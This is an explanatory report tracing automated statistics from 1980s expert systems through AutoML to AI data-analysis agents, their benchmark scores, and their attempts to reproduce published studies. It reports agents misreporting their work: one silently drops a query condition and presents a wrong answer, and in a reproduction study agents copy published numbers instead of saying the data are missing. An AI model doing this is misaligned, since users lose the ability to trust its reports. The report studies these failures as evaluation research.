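In 1987 Gale still considered REX and its rivals feasibility demonstrations, not yet ready even for friendly test users. He expected several commercial systems within ten years and thought the most advanced would handle all of their users' routine statistical problems. Pregibon was much less hopeful in a 1991 talk at a forum on statistical software. Peng (2013) quotes the talk at length in *(Back to) The Future of Statistical Software #futureofstats*.

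Pregibon said REX never had any users, only statisticians who looked over his shoulder and objected that they would have done the analysis differently. REX proposed a change and left the decision to the user, but the statisticians wanted more control than that. Non-statisticians loved REX and wanted less control. He said "they wanted answers" rather than a system.

Pregibon also learned that subject-matter context is "hard to ignore and even harder to incorporate into software". He therefore aimed to cover only the steps after someone has decided to run a regression, and said the most interesting things statisticians do probably come earlier. In the National Research Council's *Afternoon Discussion* (1991), which records exchanges at the same forum, he said the hardest part of an analysis is recognising what the problem really is and what to disregard.

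Some of this context is basic. A check on single variables could flag the student who reported 200 hours of study a week as unusual, but only someone who knows that the numbers are hours in a week can tell that 200 is impossible. Pregibon criticised statisticians, himself included, for writing procedures that ignored information such as the units of the data. ASA, a system that Richard O'Keefe built at Edinburgh, did use units. One dataset recorded rainfall as a volume, which is a length cubed, so ASA's rules suggested taking the cube root. This made the data reasonably symmetric, whereas neither a square root nor a logarithm had been entirely satisfactory.

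Robert Blum's RX, built at Stanford, went furthest in representing subject knowledge. It held a few hundred medical concepts and a network of known causes and effects. Its data were the records of 500 patients with lupus, who averaged 50 clinic visits each. To study whether a steroid raises cholesterol, RX could use the network to find other variables that might affect either one. It then chose whether to drop certain patients, drop certain periods or add the variables to a regression. The lecturer faces this kind of decision with last year's marks. But RX's knowledge covered a single database, and Gale thought that moving it to another would take a lot of human effort. In practice, RX also chose regression every time.

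Other systems tried to get the missing information from the user. STATPATH asked yes-or-no questions to find a suitable technique, but people who don't know which technique to use often can't answer those questions either. If a user replied "unknown", the program followed both branches, so ten such replies in a row could lead to 1,024 paths.

Writing the knowledge down by hand was also very slow. Gale estimated that a good programmer could write about a million bits of program a year, and that the statistical literature filled 30,000 volumes of a million bits each, so one programmer would need 30,000 years. He did not expect computers to be able to use the books and journals directly in the foreseeable future, but language models did so about 35 years later.

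More modest advisory programs did reach the market. One, Statistical Navigator, asked researchers about their data and recommended a test, but according to a speaker at the 1991 forum, it did not analyse the data. The Scientist's *New Help for Researchers with Rusty Statistical Skills* reports that Edward Brent, president of the company that made it, preferred the term "decision support system" because he feared that "expert system" suggested people should accept its answers blindly. Some ordinary packages suggested a likely next step based on the graph or table a user had open. Pregibon said that their makers had probably seen the merit of this approach before he did, and were "successful where I was not".

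### How AutoML searches for a model

AutoML mostly avoids the problem of context because its task is narrower. It predicts one column of a table from the others, and a score measures how well it does. By the mid-2010s such tools were good enough that respondents to KDnuggets polls and the consultancy Gartner were predicting that much of data science would be automated.

Suppose a broadband company wants to know which customers are about to leave. It has a table of 1,000 past customers, 200 of whom left. Four of the rows look like this:

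| Months as customer | Monthly bill | Support calls | Left within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £42 | 4 | Yes |
| 41 | £30 | 0 | No |
| 17 | £55 | 1 | No |
| 8 | £38 | 3 | Yes |

One possible model is a decision tree, which sorts customers by a series of questions, such as whether they made more than two support calls. The analyst has to set a minimum size for the final groups. If the minimum is two customers, the tree will pick up chance patterns in the data, and if it is 300, the tree will miss real ones. Settings like this are called hyperparameters.

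Cross-validation compares the options on customers that the model has not seen. The software splits the table into, say, five parts, or folds, of 200 customers. It fits the model to four folds, predicts who left in the fifth and counts the errors. It repeats this until each fold has been the test once, and then averages the results:

score = (error on fold 1 + … + error on fold 5) / 5

*Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) treated the choice of model as one more setting and ran a single search over all 39 classification methods in WEKA, a free machine-learning package, together with their settings and ways of choosing which columns to use. Trying every combination would have taken too long. For the support vector machine alone, ten values for each of its six numerical settings would give a million combinations, and five one-second fits for each combination would take 58 days.

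Auto-WEKA instead uses the scores it already has to predict which combination to try next. Suppose the best error so far is 15%. One combination will almost certainly have an error of 14%, a gain of 1 point. Another has an even chance of an error of 10% or 20%. It would gain 5 points half the time and nothing otherwise, since the search can keep its old best, so its expected gain is 2.5 points. The search picks the riskier combination, updates its predictions with the result, and repeats until time runs out.

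One version of Auto-WEKA also saves time by dropping a weak candidate after a single fold, and it picks every second candidate at random in case its predictions are misleading. On the customer table, a simplified search might go like this, with invented scores:

| Candidate | Error on each fold | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 17, 18, 16, 19, 15% | 17% | Best so far |
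| Tree, groups of at least 2 | 21% | – | Drop after one fold |
| Tree, groups of at least 20 | 15, 16, 14, 17, 13% | 15% | New best |
| Nearest neighbour | 24% | – | Drop after one fold |
| Random forest of 500 trees | 13, 15, 13, 16, 13% | 14% | New best |

Thornton and colleagues tested the method on 21 datasets, and it often did much better than standard ways of choosing a model and its settings. Later tools built on the idea. Auto-sklearn, for example, starts from settings that worked on similar datasets and combines several good models instead of keeping only one.

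### What AutoML leaves to people

Somebody has to choose the score, and the error rate, which is the obvious choice, can be a bad one. In the customer table, a model that predicts that nobody will leave is wrong about only 20% of customers. Suppose missing a customer who leaves costs the company £100, and offering a needless discount to a loyal one costs £10. A model that misses 100 leavers and wrongly flags 40 loyal customers makes 140 errors and costs £10,400. A model that misses 40 leavers and wrongly flags 160 loyal customers makes 200 errors but costs only £5,600. A search that minimises errors will choose the first model, which costs £4,800 more.

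The winner's score also usually overstates its accuracy. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true error of 15%. With 1,000 customers, chance moves each measured error by about 1.1 points, so the best of 100 independent results would be around 12%. The scores of candidates tested on the same customers tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. The usual remedy is to set some customers aside before the search starts and test only the winner on them.

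A more serious failure occurs when the table contains information from the future. Suppose one column records whether the customer has returned the company's router. Customers do this after they leave, so the column identifies the leavers almost perfectly. The search will find a model with an error of perhaps 1%, and cross-validation will not reveal the problem because the held-out data includes the same column. But none of the company's current customers has returned a router, so the model will predict that nobody will leave. To prevent this, someone has to know when each value entered the database and rebuild the table as it stood on the day of the prediction.

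The company can predict correctly which customers will leave and still not know what to do about it. Suppose 90 of the 300 customers who received a discount left (30%), against 110 of the 700 who did not (16%). The discount would help a model predict who will leave. But if staff offered discounts mainly to people who had threatened to leave, stopping the discounts might drive even more of them away. The company could measure the effect of discounts by offering them to customers at random. An AutoML search does not include this experiment, because it only looks for the model with the best score on the existing data.

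Using AutoML also takes some expertise. *AutoML in Cybersecurity* (2025) compared several tools on security data and concluded that choosing one is not trivial, so developers end up comparing AutoML tools much as they used to compare models. It warns that people who don't understand a tool can quickly produce a biased model with it. In several cases the researchers could not identify which models a tool had combined into its final answer.

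### AutoML against data scientists

*Can AutoML outperform humans?* (Hanussek, Blohm and Kintz, 2020) compared four AutoML tools with the best human results on 12 public datasets, six for sorting cases into classes and six for predicting a number. The datasets came from OpenML, where people submit models and see their scores on a leaderboard. The human result for each dataset was the best leaderboard entry that did not mention AutoML. Each tool had one hour for each of ten folds.

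The best AutoML tool matched or beat the best human result on 7 of the 12 datasets. Three of these were ties on easy tasks where both had perfect scores. AutoML won the other four, which all involved predicting a number. It won two by about 2% and reduced the error by 73% and 97% on the other two. Gaps that large suggest that few people had tried hard on those datasets, or that there was a mistake in the comparison. People won on the remaining five datasets, each time by less than 2%.

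The headline figure of 7 out of 12 therefore obscures the more useful result that, on most of the datasets, an hour of machine time per fold was enough to come within 2% of the best human result. More time did not necessarily help. On a credit-risk dataset, the best tool scored slightly worse with five hours per fold than with one.

Hanussek and colleagues also tried AutoML on a dataset of more than 300,000 records from one of their own projects. Its average error was 25% lower than that of their earlier, conventional model. But the data were not suitable for AutoML until data scientists had cleaned them during that project, and cleaning is often the stage that takes most of the time.

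AutoML tools did worse against stronger human competition. *Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (2019) tested them on two contests from Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to make the best predictions. Each tool had one hour, and the best human entries clearly beat all of them. People who overtook the best tool did so an average of 8.57 hours after their first attempt. That figure comes from the contest leaderboard, so it probably includes breaks. By 2020 the team behind AutoGluon, a newer tool, had reported beating most human entrants in some Kaggle contests, though *AutonoML* (2020), a review of the field, found mixed results in the few independent tests.

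### AutoML in 2025 and 2026

AutoML is now an ordinary tool for getting a good predictive model quickly. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025) describes AutoGluon as close to expert level on standard benchmarks, but notes that users of commercial platforms still need a basic understanding of machine learning. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a teaching text, recommends using AutoML to reach a baseline quickly so the analyst can concentrate on interpretation. It describes the software as amplifying experts' skills rather than replacing them.

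It is less clear how many people use AutoML, because recent papers still rely on old surveys. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), which examines AutoML in human resources, cites a 2020 survey by the research firm Forrester in which 61% of data and analytics decision-makers at companies using AI said they had adopted AutoML. That figure excludes companies that did not use AI, and it does not measure how much work AutoML did. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) draws on Kaggle's 2021 survey, which found that use of AutoML was rising but that linear and logistic regression were still among the most common methods.

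The main change since then is that language-model agents can now operate the AutoML software. Researchers published several such systems in 2025, including one for microscope images of tissue. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (2026) covers how to judge an agent's intermediate decisions as well as its results. An agent that reads the column names might flag that current customers are unlikely to have returned a router, while an ordinary AutoML search would treat that column as a useful predictor.

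## How do AI agents analyse data, and how do they score on set tasks?

Unlike an AutoML search, an AI agent can start with a question in ordinary language and a folder of untidy files, so it can take on some of the cleaning and much of the choice of method that AutoML left to people. The best agents in the 2026 benchmark papers still failed a large share of their set tasks, although newer models have since replaced the ones that most of these papers tested.

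### One run from question to answer

DS-STAR, an agent that Google researchers built in 2025, is easy to follow because it keeps the steps of its work separate. It makes separate calls to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write the plan, write the code and judge the result (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, *DS-STAR*, 2025). The researchers tested it on DABStep, a benchmark of 450 questions about the same seven files of card-payment data, which include a table of about 138,000 payments and a list of 1,000 fee rules.

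One question is how the February 2023 fees of a merchant called Rafa_AI would have changed if the rate in fee rule 17 had been 99. DS-STAR starts by writing and running a short script for each file to print details such as column names and types. It adds these descriptions to the later prompts, so the model has them before it plans anything.

The planner then proposes one step at a time. For Rafa_AI, the first step was to select the merchant's payments from day 32 to day 59 of the year. The second was to calculate the fees Rafa_AI had actually paid by matching each payment to a fee rule, but the program for this step crashed. The merchant file stored the name of Rafa_AI's bank as a list with one entry, and the code tried to put the whole list into a column of 2,126 payments. A debugging call used the error message to change the code so that it took the entry out of the list.

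Once the code runs, a call named the verifier takes the question, the plan, the code and the output, and returns "sufficient" or "insufficient". Here it returned "insufficient" because the program had only calculated the original fees. A router then chooses between adding a step and going back. It added a step to recalculate all the fees with the new rate and subtract. The verifier returned "insufficient" again, and the router marked the new step as wrong. DS-STAR deletes a wrong step and everything after it, and the planner writes another. Nam and colleagues chose this over editing because they found that edited steps tended to become too complicated and fail again.

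The replacement picked out only the payments that rule 17 covers, which came to €686.48. The old rate was 60 and rates are in ten-thousandths, so the change is

(99 − 60) × 686.48 / 10,000 = €2.68

The verifier rejected this too, and then rejected the planner's next attempt, which did the same sum with 686.48 typed in as a constant. The verifier gives no reason when it returns "insufficient", so the planner had to revise its plan without feedback on what was missing. In the fifth round it planned to calculate the fees on those payments before and after the change, which is another way to get the same number.

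A run like this is typical of harder questions. *DS-STAR* (Yoon and Nam, 2025), a summary on Google's research site, reports that hard DABStep questions took 5.6 rounds on average and easy ones 3.0. On average, each question cost $0.23 and took about three minutes, compared with $0.09 and just over a minute for a simpler agent using the same model.

### What the checking contributes

Nam and colleagues removed parts of DS-STAR to see how much each one mattered. DABStep has 378 hard questions, so their percentages convert to these counts:

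| Version | Hard questions right, out of 378 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 48 |
| DS-STAR without the file descriptions | 102 |
| DS-STAR without the verifier | 131 |
| DS-STAR without the router | 151 |
| Full DS-STAR | 171 |

The file descriptions matter most. Without the verifier, the agent wrote its whole plan at once and accepted it as soon as the code ran without crashing, so it got 40 fewer answers right.

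The verifier probably does not catch many wrong calculations, though. When Nam and colleagues gave it only the question and the plan, without the code or its output, DS-STAR still got 166 right. With a much smaller model as the verifier, it got 161. Since the verifier works almost as well without the results, it must mostly be detecting unfinished plans.

### How a misread column gets through

An agent can tell that something is wrong when its code crashes, but misreading a column usually doesn't cause a crash. Another DABStep question asks for the three countries with the highest average transaction value among one merchant's NexPay payments in the last quarter of 2023. NexPay is a value in the column `card_scheme`. The simpler agent failed to find it and wrote in a code comment, "I will assume that the question is flawed". It dropped the NexPay condition, averaged all of the merchant's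 payments and printed three countries. The output had the right format, so only someone who read the code or already knew the answer would have noticed that it answered a different question.

DS-STAR got this question right because its file descriptions led it to the correct column. But its code kept every payment from day 274 onwards without checking the year, a check the simpler agent had made. This didn't affect the answer here, but in a file covering two years, the code would have mixed payments from both, again without an error message.

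Fee rules raise a similar problem, because a payment can match more than one. In the Rafa_AI run, DS-STAR's code applied the first matching rule in the file. In a report on the same data, an extended version of DS-STAR chose the rule with the most matching conditions. The two methods can give different fees for the same payment without either making the code crash.

Sometimes the files can't settle what a column means. Zhu (2026), in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent whether they sleep longer on days when they walk more. A day with very few steps might be a quiet day, or a day when the person took their watch off. Suppose the records cover five days:

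| Steps recorded | Hours of sleep |
|---|---|
| 500 | 6 |
| 500 | 6 |
| 6,000 | 7 |
| 8,000 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 7 |

A regression on all five days gives about seven more minutes of sleep per 1,000 steps. If the watch was off on the two 500-step days, those days should be excluded, and the other three show no relationship. Zhu, a statistician, wants agents to ask the person whether the watch was off, and notes that prominent data agents are built around completing the task they receive. An agent built that way will run the regression and report the seven minutes.

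### Five benchmarks

Five benchmark papers from 2026 cover most kinds of set task. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam et al.) has agents analyse data in ordinary programs on a Linux desktop, using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong et al.) contains 102 tasks from the business of the Chinese fintech company Ant Group, plus 242 generated from public datasets and checked by experts. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng et al.) asks agents to write the database code that turns raw records into usable tables, and to answer open business questions. *DSAEval* takes its problems from popular Kaggle notebooks and from textbooks. *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam et al.) has agents find the data on websites before analysing it.

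| Benchmark | Tasks | Scoring | Best result (model's release) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSAgentBench, Rahman and colleagues | 275 | A program checks the output, and a task counts if it scores at least 0.95 out of 1 | 56.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 85.1% |
| AgenticDataBench, Sun and colleagues | 344 | Average mark, with partial credit | 48.8%, Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | – |
| DAComp, Lei and colleagues | 210 | Programs test the engineering; a language model marks the analysis against a rubric | Under 20% for engineering, average below 40% for analysis (2025 models) | – |
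| *DSAEval* | 641 | Language models mark reasoning, code and result | 8.16 out of 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | – |
| WebDS, Hsu and colleagues | 870 | Share of tasks completed | 13.2%, GPT-4o (May 2024) | About 90% |

These scores are not comparable, partly because some of the tests measure much more than data analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first of 13 models on *DSAEval*, where agents write code directly. On DSAgentBench, where agents operate a desktop and are limited to 15 actions per task, it scored 9.2%, well behind the much older GPT-4o at 24.5%. Sonnet 4.5 is unlikely to be worse at statistics than GPT-4o, so the gap probably reflects how well each model could operate the desktop within that limit. Sonnet 4.6, released five months after Sonnet 4.5, scored 56.7%. Rahman and colleagues argue that the limit mattered little, because raising it to 50 actions only lifted the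 success rate from 24.5% to 25.8%. But the 24.5% is GPT-4o's score, so this is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do with more actions.

WebDS has the same problem. Some of its tasks involve computing an average from public health data, but others involve deleting a product review or buying a laptop after comparing three shops. With the same browsing software, GPT-4o completed 81% of tasks on an easier web benchmark but 13% on WebDS. Hsu and colleagues found that agents repeated themselves, took shortcuts and relied on what the model remembered even when a page contradicted it. The gap between 13% and 90% reflects trouble with finding and using websites as well as with analysis, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

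Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its code and returns the output. Sun and colleagues tried three models in four harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46.7% in one and 31.6% in another, where it often stopped early without producing a solution. Kimi K2.5 got the best overall result in that same harness. In some harnesses, agents kept reloading files of about a gigabyte until they ran out of time. The largest category of failure was data analysis itself, which covers checking and summarising data and calculating statistics.

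The human score of 85.1% on DSAgentBench comes from only three people, two applied scientists and a master's graduate, who worked in the same environment as the agents and were scored the same way. They failed 15% of the tasks, which experts had written and checked, so 100% is not a fair target for agents. Sonnet 4.6's success rate was two thirds of the human rate. On loading data from outside sources, people scored 74% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 48%. Among the large categories, Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human rate on exploring data, where it scored 65% and people scored 91%.

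### What newer models have changed

Every model in the table is older than the best ones available in late 2026. *Argo-Bench* (2026), published in October, tests agents on company data in five areas, including forecasting and compliance. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, 7.7 to 10.0 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whose scores were too close to rank. GPT-6.1 Sol beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, by 12.8 points, with an uncertainty range of 6.8 to 19.1. If one update can add that much on a benchmark built for current models, scores from February 2026 are a poor guide to how well agents perform in December.

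Reasoning effort also affects scores. Opus 5.5 gained 27 points when testers raised its effort from low to extra-high, 17 of them between low and medium. Making more attempts did not help every model. Muse Spark 1.3 made 250 model calls per task, against 82 for Opus, and scored no higher. More than half of its spending on database queries went on tasks where it scored below 5 out of 100, so it was slow to give up on them.

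### Why short questions get higher scores

DS-STAR answered 87.5% of DABStep's easy questions, while agents averaged below 40% on DAComp's open business questions. Part of the reason is that short questions have already been framed. A question asking for "the top three countries by average NexPay payment last quarter" specifies the group, the period and the statistic, so the agent only has to find the right columns. An earlier version of *DAComp* (2025) describes open-ended tasks in which the agent receives analysis-ready data and an open question, and must write a report with findings and recommendations. The agent has to choose what to measure, and it gets no error message if it leaves out an important comparison.

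Longer tasks also give agents more chances to fail. On DSAgentBench, Sonnet 4.6 solved 13 of the 15 easy tasks (87%), which need one or two steps, and 49% of the hard ones, which need five or more. If an agent had a 91% chance of completing each step, independently of the others, it would solve about 87% of tasks with one or two steps and 62% of tasks with five. So length accounts for much of the drop. The rest may come from hard tasks having more than five steps, or harder steps.

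A short answer also doesn't show how the agent reached it. DS-STAR left out the year filter but lost no marks, because its three countries were right. Someone marking a full report could have noticed the omission and deducted marks.

Open-ended work does not always score lower, however. DAComp's engineering tasks have outputs that a program can test, and agents did worse on them than on the open questions, because a pipeline with several stages has to work from end to end. On *DSAEval*, the work is open-ended and the scores look high. Its overall mark is

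0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × code + 0.4 × result

On *DSAEval*, an agent that scores 9 for its method, 9 for its code and 2 for a badly wrong answer gets 6.2 out of 10 overall, while the same work would score zero on DABStep. Language models produced *DSAEval*'s reference answers by summarising the highest-voted notebooks, and the models under test may well have been trained on those notebooks.

A language model acting as judge may reward things that a client would not. Nam and colleagues extended DS-STAR to write whole reports, and a language model preferred these to a rival agent's in over 88% of comparisons, though the rival was a much smaller model. One sample report promises merchants savings of €15,000 to €25,000 a year and is dated October 2023, about two years before DS-STAR existed.

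### Does an agent give the same answer twice?

An analysis is hard to trust if repeating it gives a different answer. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company deepsense.ai, tested whether AI agents reach the same answer when they repeat an analysis. Exploratory analysis means looking through data for patterns before testing a particular claim. The study simulated a supply chain in which some producers delivered poor batches of some goods. No column recorded quality, so an agent had to infer poor quality from orders, deliveries and falling sales, then list the supplier-product pairs responsible.

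The score was the number of pairs in both the agent's list and the true list, divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose the true list has four pairs and the agent names three, two of them correctly. Two pairs are in both lists and five are in at least one, so the agent scores 0.4.

The study tested 15 configurations, each a model at a given effort setting, five times under each of four conditions, for a total of 300 runs. The average score was 0.36. Adding extra summary tables or wording the request more clearly hardly changed the score, but a weaker pattern in the data cut it from 0.41 to 0.23. GPT-5.4 at its highest effort averaged 0.87, far ahead of GPT-5.2, which came next with 0.65.

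To measure consistency, Łabędzki and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the five scores by their average. This ratio was 0.12 for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort and 0.37 for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort had a ratio of 2.0, the maximum for five scores. That happens only when exactly one of the five runs scores above zero, so it must have happened under all four conditions. Several configurations had perfect runs, so the task was not impossible or ambiguous. Łabędzki and colleagues conclude that most of the agents sometimes found a workable approach and sometimes didn't.

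They combine the average and the ratio into one figure, which they call business utility:

average score × e^(−2.25 × ratio^0.88)

An agent that scores 0.6 every time has a utility of 0.6. An agent that scores 1 three times and 0 twice has the same average, but its ratio is 0.82 and its utility is about 0.09. This penalty seems too harsh. The numbers 2.25 and 0.88 come from research on how people feel about losing money, and there is no particular reason to apply them here. If someone can easily check the answers, the second agent may be more useful. On a question with one right answer, the majority answer from five runs of such an agent would be right about 68% of the time, provided its mistakes are independent.

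An agent can also be consistently wrong, for example by ignoring the NexPay condition every time. GPT-5.4 mini at low effort scored almost exactly zero in nearly every run. Steady scores don't always mean steady answers either, because two runs can get the same score with different lists. The study covered only one simulated business, with five runs per condition.

Newer models still vary from run to run. *DataSense-Bench* (October 2026) ran each agent three times, scored five entries from each run, and calculated how well the order of the entries matched their scores. A correlation of 1 means that the agent's entries were in order from best to worst. GPT-6 Astra got 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0 in its three runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 got −0.3, 0.6 and 0.4. With only five entries, a random order would typically give a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5, so Fable's ordering is hard to distinguish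 from chance. The entries' scores were much steadier. Fable's first entry, for example, scored between 34.2 and 36.0 in all three runs.

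## Can AI agents reproduce published studies?

Most of the tasks in the previous section were short tests that researchers wrote for agents. Published studies are more realistic, because each is a whole analysis that somebody did for its own sake. An agent that starts from the same data should get the published numbers, so nobody has to judge whether its report is convincing. By the first half of 2026, the best agents could rerun most published analyses if they had the original code. They did much worse with only the paper and the data, and there is little evidence that they can find new data and test a published claim on it.

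### Reproduction and replication

Reproducing a study means getting its published results again from its own data, while replicating it means testing its claim on new data. Suppose the lecturer publishes her slope of 1.5 marks per hour of study. A colleague who gets 1.5 by applying her method to her data has reproduced the result. Another who finds a similar slope among students at a different university has replicated it.

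A false finding can be reproducible. If keen students study more and would have done well anyway, the lecturer's file will give everyone the same misleading slope. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* checked 110 articles from journals that require authors to share their data and code, and reproduced more than 85% of the claims. Replication succeeds less often. According to Stewart-Williams's *Should We Trust Social Science Research?*, Andrew Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 social and behavioural findings and succeeded with only about 55%. In the successful replications, the effect was roughly half its original size.

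Reproduction also covers only part of the research, because the agent is given the question and the data, and the method too if it has the original code. If the agent's result doesn't match the paper's, either could be wrong, so several of the tests below use only studies that people have already reproduced.

### With the data and the code

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. An earlier draft, *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, gives example tasks, such as finding a standardised coefficient in a table and rounding it to three decimal places. The researchers ran each paper's code three times and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They also included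 ten tasks that were impossible because data were missing, where the right response was to report the problem. They removed titles and authors' names from the files, and the agents could not search the web.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex for 35.8%. Each paper had about four tasks, so if mistakes were independent, these figures would have been about 76% and 14%. Codex's mistakes must therefore have clustered in certain papers.

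Much of the gap came from getting the authors' code to run rather than from statistics. Such code often contains file paths that exist only on the author's computer, or needs add-on packages that the new machine lacks. Claude Code fixed these problems every time, while Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of tasks. Codex had received extra instructions on fixing them, because it scored only 47.2% with the prompt that Claude Code used. Even when Codex gave an answer, it was wrong about a quarter of the time.

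*Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) covers 384 papers, containing 3,382 statistical models, from three leading political science journals between 2010 and 2025. In its system, Claude reads error messages and decides what to do next, while fixed programs do all the calculations. The system downloads the authors' files, adjusts the file paths, runs every script and logs every regression coefficient. It then rounds the logged coefficients to the number of decimals in the paper and looks among them for a match for each coefficient in the paper's main regression tables. A paper counts as fully reproduced only if every coefficient in those tables has a match.

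Of the 384 papers, 109 had no posted files, and restrictions on data blocked another 24. The system fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251 (94.4%), or 62% of all 384. Missing material accounts for 133 of the 147 papers it did not fully reproduce. After weighting the sample to represent all the empirical, quantitative papers in the three journals, Xu and Yang estimate that 29.6% of such papers were fully reproducible before the journals tightened their data-sharing rules in 2015 and 2016, and 79.8% afterwards. For papers with files to run, the median time was under ten minutes.

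The 94.4% may be slightly too high. Suppose a paper's scripts log 200 coefficients spread evenly between −1 and 1. The chance that at least one of them rounds to 0.03 is about 63%, so a published 0.03 could easily match a coefficient from the wrong regression. A paper with one or two wrong coefficients might therefore pass by luck, though a paper with many rarely would. People reviewed the failures, but a lucky match would have counted as a success. Xu and Yang also added a rule to the system whenever a new kind of failure recurred, so the result doesn't show how well the system would handle unfamiliar kinds of files.

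### Memory and copying

An agent could also score well by remembering a paper from its training data. Alizadeh and colleagues asked both agents to identify each paper from its anonymised files. Claude Code correctly gave the title, authors, journal and year for 6 of the 54 papers, and Codex did so for none. The agents also did no worse on papers published after their training data ended. Claude Code scored 96.2% on those and 93.3% on earlier ones, and Codex scored about 62% on both.

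However, agents do seem to score higher when they can see a paper's title and authors. Alizadeh and colleagues also ran the agents on 28 social science papers from an older benchmark, CORE-Bench, which leaves both visible. Both agents got every task right. With the names removed, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. Some of the drop could come from the editing, since removing names from file paths can break code, but scores on benchmarks that leave the names in are probably too high.

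The researchers then gave the agents each paper with its code and data. In a third condition, they also told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and pick the results closest to the published ones.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
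| Data, code and paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90% |
| Data, code, paper and instruction to match it | 94.1% | 70% | 74.1% | 60% |

Overall accuracy rose a little, but on the ten impossible tasks the agents began copying numbers from the paper instead of reporting that the data were missing. Claude Code scored 100% on these tasks without the paper, 63.3% with the paper alone, and 70% with both the paper and the instruction. Alizadeh and colleagues emphasise the effect of the instruction by comparing the 70% with the 100%, but the score had already fallen when the agent was given the paper alone. The difference between 63.3% and 70% is two answers out of 30 (ten tasks over three runs). The instruction had a clearer effect on Codex, whose right answers fell from 27 to 18.

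The other 211 tasks could not reveal copying, because Alizadeh and colleagues had kept only results on which the code and the paper agreed. An agent that copied the published number got the same mark as one that ran the analysis. In ordinary use, the code and the paper can disagree. In an example from Alizadeh and colleagues, the code produces an effect of 0.12 (p = 0.08) but the paper reports 0.18 (p = 0.03). An agent told to match the paper could change the control variables or drop some of the sample until it got 0.18, then report a successful reproduction. A later section covers how much results vary with the specification.

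### With the paper and the data, but no code

In principle, other researchers can repeat a study from its methods section alone. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested whether agents can do so on 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had already reproduced in full. Language models described each paper's method without its results and turned its tables into blank forms. Given these and the original data, the agents had to write Python code to fill in the forms. They never saw the paper or the original code, which averaged 5,324 lines and was mostly in Stata or R. In early trials, agents that could see the results had often copied them.

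The best agent was GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, an open-source harness. It got the sign right on 91% of the coefficients it produced, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its coefficients fell within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, but it produced only 81% of the coefficients in the papers, so it came that close on about 65% of all published coefficients. In another harness, the same model got only 78% of signs right. In OpenCode it made more than twice as many tool calls as the other agents, took longer and cost more.

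A margin of 1.96 standard errors is generous for a reproduction, because the agent works with the same sample as the original study. The lecturer's published slope is 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5, so any answer between 0.52 and 2.48 would count as a match. That range includes the statistically insignificant 0.6 she got after adding last year's marks. When a match had to be almost exact, the strongest agents reproduced a little over 40% of coefficients.

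Kohler and colleagues had another agent compare the two sets of code to find out why the numbers differed. The largest group of discrepancies arose because papers left out or misdescribed something in their code. The agents' mistakes were the second-largest group, but made up a fairly small part of the total for the strongest agents. Missing data and errors in the extracted descriptions caused others.

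In one case, the data file recorded political parties as numbers, and the authors had not explained which number meant Democrats. Claude Code wrongly assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. A careful analyst might have checked the file against known election results, so the error could be counted as Claude Code's own mistake rather than a gap in the study's documentation. The division between gaps and agent errors also depends on the judgement of GPT-5.4, which was one of the models under test.

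Agents sometimes miss the importance of a necessary detail that is in the paper. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes agents that worked through 14 astronomy papers. In the test case, they ran 12 preplanned analyses of the same data. According to a Russian report on the study, *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), the estimates ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one matched the published value of about 2.70. The match depended on a small correction to the measured positions of stars. The paper included this correction, but the agents did not connect it with the result until the analyses showed its effect. The researchers also found ambiguities in 11 of the 13 *Nature* papers in their sample.

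In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave agents each paper in full, including its results, along with the data and one claim to test. The agents had to calculate their answer, not copy it. Claude Opus 4.7 analysed 180 studies five times each and produced a usable estimate for 169. The researchers converted every result to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The agent's average estimate was within 0.05 of the original in 24% of the studies and within 0.20 in 50%. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 34% and 58%.

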